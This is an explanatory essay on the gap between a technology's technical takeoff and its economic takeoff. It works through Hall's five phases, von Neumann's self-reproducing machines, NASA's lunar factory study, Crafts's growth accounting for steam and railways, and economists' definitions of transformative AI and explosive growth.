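# Technical and economic takeoff: when new technologies become workable and when they become transformative

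## What are technical and economic takeoff, and where does the distinction come from?

The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, but decades passed before large numbers of people travelled by air. Some technologists treat these as two separate turning points. *Technical takeoff* is when a working version of a technology performs its essential function and becomes the base for steady improvement. *Economic takeoff* is when the technology has spread widely enough to change what the economy produces and how.

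The terms come from J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who set them out in *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, a talk in Palo Alto, California, on 16 January 2010. Hall had spent two decades at Rutgers University, mostly as a programmer and computer architect, and according to his *Curriculum Vitae* had worked on roadmap projects for both nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was also president of the Foresight Institute, which hosted the talk. The institute explains in *What Foresight is about* that its founders set it up to extend the ideas K. Eric Drexler popularised in *Engines of Creation*.

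Those ideas centre on *molecular manufacturing*, building products by mechanically positioning molecules. This is the original meaning of nanotechnology, which is much narrower than the current one. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, applies the word to almost any work with matter below a few hundred nanometres. Hall (2024) notes in *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers, that this includes today's computer chips and practically all of molecular biology. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and do the range of mental work that people do.

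The conference deliberately paired AI with nanotechnology. In its announcement, *Foresight 2010*, the institute argued that both could undergo an "exponential takeoff" within a few decades, driven by feedback loops within and between them. In Hall's slides, AI would supply design and control for nanotechnology, which would supply computers, sensors and moving parts for AI. The announcement also compared economic growth of up to 7% a year since the Industrial Revolution with growth of up to 70% a year in computing capability. A quantity doubles in about ten years at 7% and in about sixteen months at 70%. The organisers wanted to know what would happen if manufacturing and intellectual work began growing at the faster rate.

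### Hall's five phases

Hall divides a technology's rise into inspiration, theoretical underpinnings, experimentation, technical takeoff and economic takeoff, in that order. His slides fill in the phases for five technologies.

| Technology | Inspiration | Theoretical underpinnings | Experimentation | Technical takeoff | Economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Horses | Discovery of the atmosphere | Newcomen's engine, valve control, coal-mine pumps | Watt, machine tools, high pressure | Railways, steamships, steam shovels, tractors, looms, factories |
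| Air transport | Birds | Aerodynamics of lift | Lilienthal, gliders, wind tunnel | Wright brothers, wing-warping | Airmail, First World War fighters, passenger service |
| Computers | Manual calculation | Jacquard, Hollerith, Turing | Data processing, Norden bombsight, ENIAC | Von Neumann architecture (programs stored as data) | Computerised engineering, accounting, databases, process control |
| Nanotechnology | Life | Molecular biology, chemistry, mechanical engineering | Nanodevices, positional chemistry, atomically precise fabrication | Molecular machine tools | Nanofactories, molecular-level recycling, cheap super-materials, "Moore's Law in manufacturing" |
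| General AI | Brains | Computation, control theory, neuroscience and psychology | Computers, software, networks, complex systems | Self-improving software | Robust, trainable AI; useful robots, robo-cars, natural language interfaces |

The steam row is the easiest to follow because Hall tells the story at more length in the 2024 primer. Evangelista Torricelli discovered that a vacuum can produce a force. Inventors used this in low-pressure engines, where condensing steam leaves a vacuum that draws a piston into a cylinder. The early ones burned so much coal that they made sense only at coal mines, where they pumped out water. Better engines later powered metalworking, and better metalworking allowed high-pressure engines, in which steam pushes the piston directly. Those engines were light enough to put on vehicles.

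For nanotechnology and general AI, the last two columns were forecasts. Before the talk, Hall guessed in *Nanotech and AI*, a short post on the institute's site, that "real AI" was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

### Why start from nature?

Near the start of the talk, Hall asks how anyone can know that a technology is possible before someone has built it. His answer, given in the inspiration column, is that nature already contains a system that does the kind of thing its would-be inventors want. Birds are heavier than air and can fly, cells run on molecular machinery, and brains think.

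The next step is to separate the functions of the natural system. A bird's wing provides lift through its shape, propulsion by flapping and control by warping. Aircraft builders could divide these functions among fixed wings, propellers and ailerons (hinged flaps that roll the aircraft). Hall hopes for something similar with the cell and the brain. The cell works by positionally controlled chemistry and by letting molecules drift to where they react. He describes the brain as combining imitation and feedback in a massively parallel network. He thinks engineers who understood either one deeply enough could build a version that is faster, more efficient or suited to different purposes.

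This existence proof refutes the claim that physical law forbids flying machines, molecular machinery or general intelligence. It doesn't show what the technology would cost, when it would arrive, or whether it could improve on nature in the ways that make it attractive. For example, Hall's 2024 primer describes ATP synthase, a rotary motor made of protein, which in bacteria can turn at up to 39,000 revolutions per minute. Hall then suggests that an electric motor made of strong materials and running in a vacuum could turn at something like 200 billion, but the bacterial motor doesn't prove this, so the claim needs a separate argument.

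Some of the historical rows also fit the argument better than others. Aircraft designers did learn about wings from birds. Horses showed that something could pull a heavy load, but the steam engine's design took nothing from a horse's anatomy. Clerks did manual calculation, so it is a model in nature only if human work counts as part of nature.

### Rostow's take-off

Economists had been using the word "take-off" for half a century before Hall's talk. W. W. Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied it to whole national economies. In his 1956 article *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, he proposed that economic growth centres on two or three decades in which a society transforms itself, after which growth is "more or less automatic".

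Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) placed take-off third among five stages. A traditional society first builds the conditions for growth, then takes off, then spends decades maturing as modern technology spreads across its whole economy, and finally turns to mass consumption. During take-off, investment might rise from around 5% of national income to 10% or more. New industries reinvest much of their profits in new plant, which creates demand for other industries' goods. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, those of France and the United States to the several decades before 1860, and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Maturity followed about sixty years after a take-off began, though he warned against treating that figure dogmatically.

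In this account, new technology can trigger take-off. In a talk to American diplomats, *The Relation Between Political and Economic Development* (1956), Rostow traced Britain's take-off to three or four inventions that came into effect together: Arkwright's spinning method once the patent had lapsed, Watt's efficient steam engine, the use of coke to make iron, and Whitney's cotton gin. British society was ready to absorb them. Elsewhere the trigger could be political, as with Japan's new governments after 1868.

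In the same talk, Rostow gave a test for take-off that also works well for single technologies. He thought a take-off needed about twenty years because an economy must get through a large change of direction before anyone can rule out a "one-shot spurt". American industry grew in a spurt before 1815 but fell back when British imports returned. In the 1840s, a railway boom along the eastern seaboard ended in a crisis, but investors and builders shifted their efforts to the west in the 1850s and growth continued, so Rostow counted only this later episode as a take-off.

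Hall's slides do not mention Rostow. Both schemes have five stages and growth that feeds on itself, but the similarity may be only a shared metaphor. Rostow's stages describe a country, while Hall's describe a technology.

### Invention, innovation, diffusion

The other source of the distinction does follow single technologies. *Technological Change and the Environment* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2001) gives the standard version, which has three stages. *Invention* is the first development of a new product or process. *Innovation* is when a firm puts it on the market, which never happens to most inventions. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology among the people and firms that could use it. The paper's example is a cleaner hybrid engine. One firm invents it, that firm or another offers it in new cars, and drivers buy the cars, but the air gets cleaner only when people drive those cars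 in place of others.

Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve. Use starts low, accelerates until an inflection point, then grows more slowly as it nears its limit. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, stresses that the economic benefits come only as a technology spreads, which sometimes takes decades.

Jaffe and colleagues, like most writers, credit the three stages to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, argues that this credit is mostly mistaken. Schumpeter held that invention was "without importance to economic analysis" and used the word diffusion only once. His own sequence ran from innovation through imitation to effects on the economy. Godin finds the older source in anthropology, where scholars had disagreed over whether distant societies had similar customs and tools because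 of independent invention or borrowing. In 1923 Clark Wissler reconciled the two explanations by treating them as successive stages, with invention first and diffusion after it. Economists were writing down similar sequences by about 1950, and Edwin Mansfield's 1968 version became a convention. Godin cannot tell whether the economists borrowed the idea or arrived at it independently.

The anthropologists had also noticed that people rework new things as they take them up, which the tidy sequence tends to leave out. Bronisław Malinowski insisted that diffusion is "always a readaptation". Hall allows for this in one of his slides on technical takeoff, where he writes that "everything afterward will be done differently anyway".

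### What Hall's version adds

Hall's first three phases roughly divide invention into stages, and economic takeoff falls somewhere along the diffusion curve. Hall adds technical takeoff, a turning point in a technology's engineering that has its own properties. For many technologies, one of these is what Hall calls autogeny, the capacity of a system to produce or extend systems of its own kind.

Hall's examples show that technical takeoff can come before or after innovation, the moment of first sale. Hall classes Newcomen's engines as experimentation, even though mine owners were already using them to pump water. The Wright brothers had reached technical takeoff but had no buyer when the US Army turned their aeroplane down.

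Economic takeoff is harder to pin down, partly because Hall marks it with lists of products. His entries for aviation begin with airmail and wartime fighters, which is early if the standard is a changed economy. Economists would look for two other signs. One is whether the invention has become a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that many industries use and that prompts further inventions in each, as steam and electricity did. The other is *productivity*, the amount of output that an economy gets from a given amount of input. The simplest measure is output per hour of work. A broader one, leaving out the environmental inputs that Jaffe and colleagues include, comes from the equation

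$$y = A + \beta_L l + \beta_K k$$

Here *y* is the growth rate of output, *l* and *k* are the growth rates of labour and capital, and each β is the percentage by which output rises when the corresponding input rises by 1%. Suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 1% with a β of 0.7, and capital by 3% with a β of 0.3. The inputs account for 1.6 percentage points of growth, which leaves 1.4 for *A*. Economists often read that remainder as technological progress, although one of the first to study it called it "a measure of our ignorance". It can also understate progress, because official price statistics only partly capture improvements in product quality.

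Hall did none of this measurement. The model comes from a slide talk and some short essays, and it is not a developed theory. The slides give no dates for the phases and no threshold for entering one. Hall was asking how to create a technology that could change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, so the three completed cases were all chosen from successes. They cannot show how often technical takeoff leads to anything larger. The model does offer a warning against judging too early. Hall (2006) recalls in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* that until about 1907, years after the Wrights had flown, the scientific consensus was that powered heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

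### "Takeoff" in debates about AI

In debates about AI, "takeoff" usually refers instead to the speed at which AI capabilities rise. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives his categories as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days). The review distinguishes takeoff from diffusion, the rate at which existing capabilities transform the economy. Capabilities could rise quickly without changing how most firms work, and modest gains could change a great deal if firms adopted them quickly.

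Other definitions are closer to economics. Tom Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from the time when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the time when it could automate all of them. This still measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to look at effects in the outside world, such as the pace of progress in batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI soon but a transformed world only much later, and calls this a belief in very slow takeoff. In Hall's terms, they expect a long gap between technical and economic takeoff.

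## What shows that a technology has reached technical takeoff?

Measuring the gap between technical and economic takeoff requires a date for technical takeoff, and it is easy to choose one that is too early. People may argue that a machine is possible before anyone can build it, and even a working machine may never lead to a better one.

Technical takeoff requires that builders can change a working version of the technology, test the change, keep it if it helps, and then repeat the process on the result. A single demonstration is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone has built a version that does its job, as Thomas Newcomen's steam engines did when they pumped water out of coal mines. A calculation that physics allows the technology is weaker still. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring* quotes Hall's claim that ordinary physics and chemistry predict that certain arrangements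 of atoms will "behave as workable machine parts", but engineers could accept every calculation behind that claim and still have no way to put the atoms in place.

A calculation can show whether a device is possible, and one good trial can show whether it works. But several successive versions are needed to show that it can be steadily improved, so nobody can be sure of that at the start.

### Hall's six properties

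Hall lists six properties of technical takeoff on a slide. The version of a technology that reaches takeoff embodies the technology's essential function, proves that the concept works, focuses technical effort, gives people practical experience, attracts money and other resources, and "forms a crack in the dam".

Anyone watching can see at once that a concept works. People on the beach with the Wright brothers in 1903 could see their machine fly, though scientists took years to accept it. Whether a technology performs its essential function is harder to judge, because someone has to decide which function is essential. Otto Lilienthal's gliders carried a person through the air in the 1890s, but Hall still classes them as experimentation, presumably because they had no engine and only crude control.

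Focused effort, practical experience and money appear over the following years, as engineers drop rival designs and investors start paying. They are weak evidence of a takeoff, since all of them can appear without one. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, Hall himself recalls that funding for AI shifted from basic research to applications in the 1970s, and that the 1980s became the decade of the expert system, a program that applies AI techniques to a practical problem. Researchers had money and plenty of practical experience, but in Hall's view they had drifted away from the central problem of building a machine that learns. A technology can also take off before anyone pays for it, as when the Wrights had a machine that flew but no buyer.

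Technical takeoff can be recognized only in hindsight, because an early advance that leads to further progress looks the same at first as one that leads nowhere.

### Autogeny

Hall wanted a target that engineers could aim for in advance, and for "many technologies" he proposes autogeny. Foresight Institute's *Autogenous or autopoietic?* defines it as the ability of a system of machines to make more of itself, or more generally to make its own parts and assemble or replace them as needed. Biologists and systems theorists use a stricter concept, autopoiesis, for systems that continuously rebuild themselves, as living cells do. An autogenous machine can make its own parts but doesn't have to keep replacing them, and it may need outside repair if it breaks.

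In an everyday machine shop, a lathe can cut shafts and screws for another lathe. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler, quoted in Make's *Retrospect* (2009), remarked that almost every machine is already the systematic product of other machines. But a machine shop also needs a machinist. Hall's sketch of a small self-copying workshop, in Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s path to nanotech part 9*, includes a machine that deposits material, a mill to finish the surfaces, and a pair of remote-controlled hands to do the machinist's work.

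Living cells make their own molecular machinery without a machinist. They contain enzymes that copy DNA, and the DNA carries the instructions for making those enzymes. The Foresight Institute points out that biologists routinely use these enzymes, while researchers who approach nanotechnology from chemistry and surface physics have mostly not looked for an equivalent.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. His 1949 lectures, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, start from a puzzle. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the means to build it, so the builder should be more complicated than what it builds. Each generation should then be simpler than the one before, yet living things reproduce without getting simpler.

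His solution uses three machines and a description. Machine A builds any machine X when it receives a coded description of X, written φ(X). Machine B copies descriptions. Machine C controls the other two. C first has B turn φ(X) into two copies. It then has A build X, which uses up one copy. Finally C attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. Since X can be any machine, let it be A, B and C together:

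$$(A+B+C) + \varphi(A+B+C) \;\longrightarrow\; (A+B+C) + \varphi(A+B+C)$$

The parent has now produced a complete child. (The parent ends up without a description, unless B makes three copies instead of two.) This works because the parent uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The chapter *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, stresses that copying alone did not interest von Neumann, since crystals can do something similar. He wanted machines that could pass on changes. If the description changes, the child and its offspring differ from the parent, which allows later generations to do things that earlier ones could not.

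Von Neumann also concluded that there is a critical size below which machines can make only simpler machines. Above that size, construction can become "explosive", with each machine making others more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of elementary parts, but he had no good estimate and no agreed way to measure complexity. He left out fuel, energy and repair.

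Hall illustrates why this would separate revolutionary technologies from gradual ones by comparing the goals of early AI with a satellite-navigation unit. The unit plans routes, speaks, and understands a few commands, which would have astonished AI researchers in the 1960s, but owning one doesn't help anyone build the next AI device. A better lathe does help to make the next lathe, so improvements can compound. The contrast is slightly overstated, because sales of navigation units can pay for better chips and software, which is also feedback. But that feedback depends on customers, and it weakens once they have all the navigation units they want.

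### What self-copying does to growth

In a hypothetical example, a factory makes 100 machines a year, and a separate machine makes one copy of itself every year. Each copy does the same, and no machine wears out.

| Years | Total from the factory | Self-copying machines | Self-copying machines with 5% of parts bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 700 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 428 |
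| 15 | 1,500 | 32,768 | 928 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,048,576 | 1,428 |

The self-copying machine looks like the worse investment for most of the first decade. It overtakes the factory in year ten, and by year twenty it is ahead by a factor of about 500.

For the right-hand column, suppose that each machine has 100 parts and can make 95 of them. The other five come from a supplier who can deliver 500 parts a year, enough for 100 new machines, and nobody stockpiles them. The population doubles each year for seven years. In the eighth year, 128 machines are ready to copy themselves, but the supplier can deliver parts for only 100 copies. From then on, the total rises by 100 a year, the same rate as the factory's total.

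A system that makes 95% of its own parts doesn't get 95% of the benefit. Cutting the share of parts it buys to 2.5% raises the limit to 200 machines a year, which allows one more year of doubling. If the supplier grows by 3% a year, the number of new machines each year also grows by 3% in the long run.

In *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, a NASA study team presented a paper design for a 100-ton factory that would land on the Moon and make 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The team called its numbers crude estimates and assumed the one-year copying time. It said that output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years if factories cooperated on each copy, so that their number grew about 2.7-fold a year. With simple doubling, the team's table gives 51,200 tons. The table also allows two calendar years for each working year.

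The team used the word *closure* for the degree to which a system can supply everything it needs to copy itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90–96%. The rest were "vitamin parts", light but hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. In the section on *Feasibility*, the team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for a design modelled on American industry, which used 84. The team suggested that importing the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper.

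That advice is sensible for a few factories, but after ten working years of simple doubling, 512 factories would be ready to copy themselves. If 5% of each copy came from Earth, that round of copying would need 2,560 tons of imports. The team estimated that four Apollo missions could carry very roughly 100 tons to the Moon, so the imports would take about 100 missions.

The parts list has a similar threshold. Suppose the tools for making each kind of part add, on average, *r* new kinds of part to the list. Those parts need tools as well, so the list grows to 1/(1 − *r*) times its original length. If *r* is 0.8, a list of 1,000 parts becomes 5,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the system cannot close. Human industry as a whole does close, since all its machines are made by other machines and the people who run them. The team didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines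 could be.

Hall uses the word "autogeny" much more loosely than this arithmetic would suggest. Foresight Institute's *The other half of nanotech* applies it to RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print parts for more RepRaps. RepRap could make only about half its parts, and a person had to assemble them. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* gives a more exact definition, under which a system is self-replicating if it makes every kind of working unit it contains. Raw materials, energy and even control can come from outside. Allowing outside inputs is reasonable because every real system needs some, but it also lets a designer make a machine count as self-replicating by reclassifying its motors as raw material. For predicting growth, it is more useful to ask whether the supply of each outside input can keep up.

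The NASA team's proposed demonstrations would make the claim easier to check. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and that copy would then have to make another, which the team called the "Fertility Test". Next, the robot would show that it could also make useful products. It would then have to work from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ores and soil. RepRap would fail the first test because a person has to assemble its parts, but it would meet part of a later one because it makes some of those parts from plastic.

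### Does it matter how a technology gets there?

Hall writes in his slides that the precise pathway to technical takeoff "doesn't matter so much", that people should try many approaches, and that everything afterwards will be done differently anyway. His model of self-copying machines gives a reason for this view, which is surprising in a talk about roadmaps.

Hall imagines a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the one before and twice as fast at copying itself. Engineers run each design for two generations and then use it to build the next. If the first step takes 100 hours, the second takes 50, the third 25, and so on. The total never exceeds 200 hours, however long the series. Hall suggests calling this scheme "Zeno's Factory". Engineers need the crude first machine for only a few days, so there is little point in perfecting it.

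Hall points out a large catch in the example, which is that all the later designs have to be ready almost at once. Build time hardly matters any more, so progress depends on how quickly the machines can be designed. Autogeny in hardware doesn't speed up the design work.

History only partly supports Hall's claim. The Wrights steered by warping their wings, and later builders switched to hinged flaps. But computer designers kept the stored-program design that Hall treats as the takeoff point and replaced the components around it. In 1949, von Neumann already expected "amplifying crystals" to replace vacuum tubes. A safer version of Hall's claim is that engineers needn't choose the best starting point, although some of what they choose may last.

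### Two hard cases: Newcomen and ENIAC

Newcomen's engine did what its buyers wanted, people learned from running it, and Watt was able to improve it. By most of Hall's six properties it should count as a takeoff, but Hall classifies it as experimentation.

Autogeny explains why. Newcomen's engines pumped water, while later engines drove metalworking tools that made better engines. Newcomen's engines burned coal and drained coal mines, so they helped supply their own fuel, but Hall's definition treats fuel as an outside input, and this loop made no engine parts. The loop that made parts appears only when steam engines and machine tools are considered together. Hall therefore lists Watt, machine tools and high pressure together, which makes steam's takeoff a period rather than a single machine.

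ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the 1940s with about 20,000 vacuum tubes, is harder to classify. It had the essential function of a computer if that function is to calculate. But Hall puts takeoff at the von Neumann architecture, in which the machine keeps its program in memory alongside its data. The stored program matters far more if the essential function is to do any task that someone can write down, because it lets people change the task without rewiring the machine.

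Stored programs also let programmers use software to make software, because one program can write, copy or translate another as data. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine depends on the same idea, since it both follows its description and copies it. The hardware also changed quickly. The fast computers under construction in 1949 needed perhaps 3,000 tubes, a reduction that *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* attributes to a different treatment of memory.

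Both classifications make sense, but Hall made them knowing how the technologies later developed. An engineer who watched mine owners buying Newcomen's engines had no machine-tool industry to compare them with, and might reasonably have concluded that a takeoff had occurred.

### Was the Wright Flyer autogenous?

Hall puts the Wright brothers at technical takeoff, even though aeroplanes don't build other aeroplanes and the Flyer contributed no parts to its successors.

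If learning counts as autogeny, the criterion can't distinguish between technologies, because people learn from almost everything they build. The Wrights' aircraft would qualify, since each flight taught them something they could use in the next machine, but so would the navigation units and chess programs that Hall uses as examples of what isn't autogeny. Foresight Institute does extend autogeny this far, applying it to science as an "ecosystem of ideas" and to any mind that learns.

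It is better to read Hall's "many technologies" literally and accept that flight is not one of them. Autogeny is therefore not necessary for technical takeoff, and it isn't sufficient either. The NASA team noted that inventors had built simple self-copying devices in the late 1950s, which worked only in highly specialised surroundings, and that programmers had written self-copying programs in many languages. Those devices did little except copy themselves.

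Autogeny therefore helps show only how fast a technology could grow after takeoff, provided that its outside inputs can grow too. The signs that takeoff has happened are a working version and a series of improvements that build on it. The Flyer meets both conditions. Newcomen's engine does too, which is a problem for Hall, unless one decides that pumping water was not steam power's essential function.

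### Readiness levels and macroinventions

Engineers who manage large projects have to judge a technology before they know how it will turn out, and many of them use technology readiness levels. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* traces the scale to Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher who devised a version with seven levels in 1974. The current scale has nine. At level 1, someone takes a result from basic science and suggests a use for it. Laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, according to *Technology Readiness Levels*, a summary from the US Government Accountability Office. At level 9, the technology is part of a larger product and has worked in its intended environment.

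Unlike Hall's criterion, the scale covers where a technology works and what it has to work with. A fuel cell that runs on a bench may fail in a spacecraft. NASA's example of quick progress up the scale is the chevron, a saw-toothed edge that makes jet engines quieter, which took about seven years to go from basic concept to commercial aircraft.

Readiness levels are much less useful for spotting a takeoff. NASA treats a major improvement as a new idea that starts again at level 1, while the original stays at level 9. Under that rule, a Newcomen engine working in a mine would have scored 9 when Watt's idea for a better engine scored 1. The level measures how mature a design is, but not how much better its successors could be. Users have found other faults too. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) began with 19 interviews at seven organisations, because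 managers were using the scale to make multimillion-dollar decisions while evidence about its problems was mostly anecdotal.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr comes closer to Hall's subject in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). According to a summary on the site bedwards, Mokyr separates radical breakthroughs, or *macroinventions*, from incremental improvements, or *microinventions*, and argues that technological progress needs both. A macroinvention resembles Hall's takeoff point, and microinventions resemble the steady improvement that follows. Unlike Hall, Mokyr doesn't assume the improvements will continue.

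Mokyr finds it easy to imagine that the improvements might have stopped. In his alternative history, the West adopts the techniques of 1750–1800, including cotton spinning, wrought iron and stationary steam engines, and gets a one-off gain from them, but doesn't develop them much further. This is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how likely this outcome was. It bears on Hall's steam row because Watt's engines date from that half-century. If Mokyr is right, Britain could have had Watt's engine without a lasting run of improvements.

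Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel. The prize's page, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), credits him with demonstrating that innovations can follow one another in a self-generating process only if people have scientific explanations of why they work. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* describes his two kinds of useful knowledge. *Prescriptive* knowledge is practical guidance on how to make something work, and *propositional* knowledge covers the patterns in nature that explain why it works.

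This is also a loop, but it works through understanding instead of machine tools, and Hall's phases have no obvious place for it. Hall puts theory second, before anyone experiments, and gives it no further role. In Mokyr's account, people have to keep adding to the theory after the breakthrough, or they run out of improvements to make. Someone judging steam power in 1790 would have needed to know how many engines were running, whether those engines were helping to make better ones, and whether anyone could explain why Watt's used less coal.

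## What shows that a technology has reached economic takeoff?

Hall's table uses two standards for economic takeoff. For steam, it lists uses that remade whole industries, such as railways and factories, while for aircraft it lists some of the first paid uses, such as airmail. By the aircraft standard, steam would have taken off economically when mine owners bought Newcomen's pumps, before it took off technically.

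At least five tests are available, and each asks for more than the one above it.

| Test | A technology passes when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First profitable use | Someone pays for it because it beats the alternatives at some task | A single niche is enough |
| Sales takeoff | Sales of the new kind of product make their first sharp, lasting rise | A minor product can pass |
| Fixed share of eventual use | It reaches 10% or 20% of the use it will finally have | Nobody knows the final level in advance |
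| Contribution to productivity | It adds a measurable amount to growth in national output per worker | The calculation needs good data and several assumptions |
| Change in the growth rate | The whole economy starts growing faster and keeps doing so | It is hard to credit the change to one technology |

The result of the fixed-share test depends heavily on what the share is measured against, even though the test looks the most precise. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reproduces estimates of the horsepower in use in Britain. In 1800, steam engines supplied 35,000 of the country's 170,000 horsepower, or 21%, and water and wind supplied the rest. In 1870, steam supplied about 2.1 million horsepower, which was 21% of the 9.7 million it would supply in 1907. A 20% threshold therefore dates steam's takeoff to 1800 if steam is compared with other power sources at the time,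 or to about 1870 if it is compared with its own later scale.

The productivity test comes closest to what economic takeoff means. The three easier tests are useful early signs. The growth-rate test is much harder to pass, and is what most people have in mind when they call AI "transformative".

### How growth accounting credits a technology

The growth-accounting equation divides growth among labour, capital and a remainder. To find one technology's part, economists separate its equipment from all other capital, and improvements in it from all other progress. Its contribution to growth in output per worker is then

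$$c = s\,k + q\,a$$

Here *s* is the share of national income earned by the technology's equipment, and *k* is the growth rate of that equipment per worker. *q* is the technology's share of national output, and *a* is the rate at which the technology becomes more productive. The first term covers having more of the technology, and the second covers improvements to it.

Crafts estimates that railways added about 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1850 and 1870. Growth in railway capital per worker contributed 0.12 points, which is its rate of 5.9% a year multiplied by the 2.1% share of railway profits in national income. Growth in railway productivity contributed the other 0.14 points, which is its rate of 3.5% a year multiplied by the railways' 4.0% share of output.

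The rate of improvement is the hardest number to find, and Crafts infers it from falling costs. In 1900 prices, a horsepower of steam cost a textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use gives about £38 million, or 1.84% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Spread over forty years, the saving comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

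Crafts finds that steam added only 0.01 points a year between 1760 and 1800 and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, although Rostow counted Watt's engine among the triggers of Britain's take-off. This rose to 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, mostly because of railways, and to 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. If a tenth of a point counts as measurable, steam reached economic takeoff when the railways were built, which matches Hall's table.

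By the same measure, information technology has contributed more than steam ever did. In Crafts's comparison figures for the United States, it added 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 between 1996 and 2001. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, an adjustment nobody can make for Victorian steam engines, but Crafts estimates that this accounts for only about 0.2 points of the difference.

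These figures don't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put some of the money into something else, perhaps canals. The method also leaves out spillovers, the gains that other businesses get without paying for them. When electricity replaced steam, for instance, factory owners could redesign their factories, and part of the resulting gain would not be counted as electricity's contribution.

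### Transformative AI and the economic singularity

Britain's economy started growing faster during the Industrial Revolution. By Crafts's figures, output grew by 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, 1.7% between 1780 and 1831, and 2.4% between 1831 and 1873. But steam alone did not produce this acceleration. It contributed almost nothing to the first increase, and even at its peak it supplied only about a sixth of total growth. More recently, world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with no acceleration that anyone could trace to a particular technology.

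Forecasters have nevertheless adopted this test for AI. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that transformative AI is software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Specifically, it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Cotra chose a definition based on effects partly to avoid arguments about whether AI would be a single program, have feelings, or be able to love.

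A model could meet this definition before it had any effect on economic growth. Cotra describes a transformative model as one that *would* double the economy within a couple of years if someone dropped it into today's world, and the forecast is for when developers could afford the computing power to train it. Such a model could exist for years without changing growth if regulators banned it or firms were slow to use it. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* restates the definition as AI that "drives" world output to grow by 20–30% a year, which seems to require that the growth actually happen. If a model had the capability but growth hadn't yet risen, transformative AI would have arrived under Cotra's definition but might not have under the restated one.

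The related term "explosive growth" refers to growth that has happened. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as growth about ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, which reviews forecasts of explosive growth, the economist Anton Korinek asks "growth in what?", because economists defined GDP from a human point of view.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus describes an *economic singularity* as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year.

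The mechanism depends on how buyers respond as computing gets cheaper. If computers account for 2% of spending and their price falls by 10% a year relative to everything else, they add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If buyers increase their use of computers by more than enough to offset the lower price, computers' share of spending rises, and each further improvement adds more to growth. Economists measure this response with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which relative use rises when the relative price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1.25, the computers' share reaches about 2.6% after ten years and their contribution about 0.26 points. At an elasticity below 1, the share shrinks, and the contribution eventually becomes negligible however much computers improve.

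The same logic applies when firms choose between workers and computers. In one simulation, Nordhaus holds the labour force constant, lets computers improve by 10% a year and sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1.25. Growth becomes explosive only after about seventy years. Wages also grow explosively, even as workers' share of income shrinks. An economy could therefore be heading for a singularity for decades without passing the growth-rate test.

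For this reason Nordhaus also looks for earlier signs, such as a rising share of income going to owners of capital and computers and software making up a rising share of the capital stock. In 2015, the United States showed those two signs, but the others, including faster productivity and wage growth, were missing. On past trends, the singularity was still about a century or more away.

### Capability speed and impact speed

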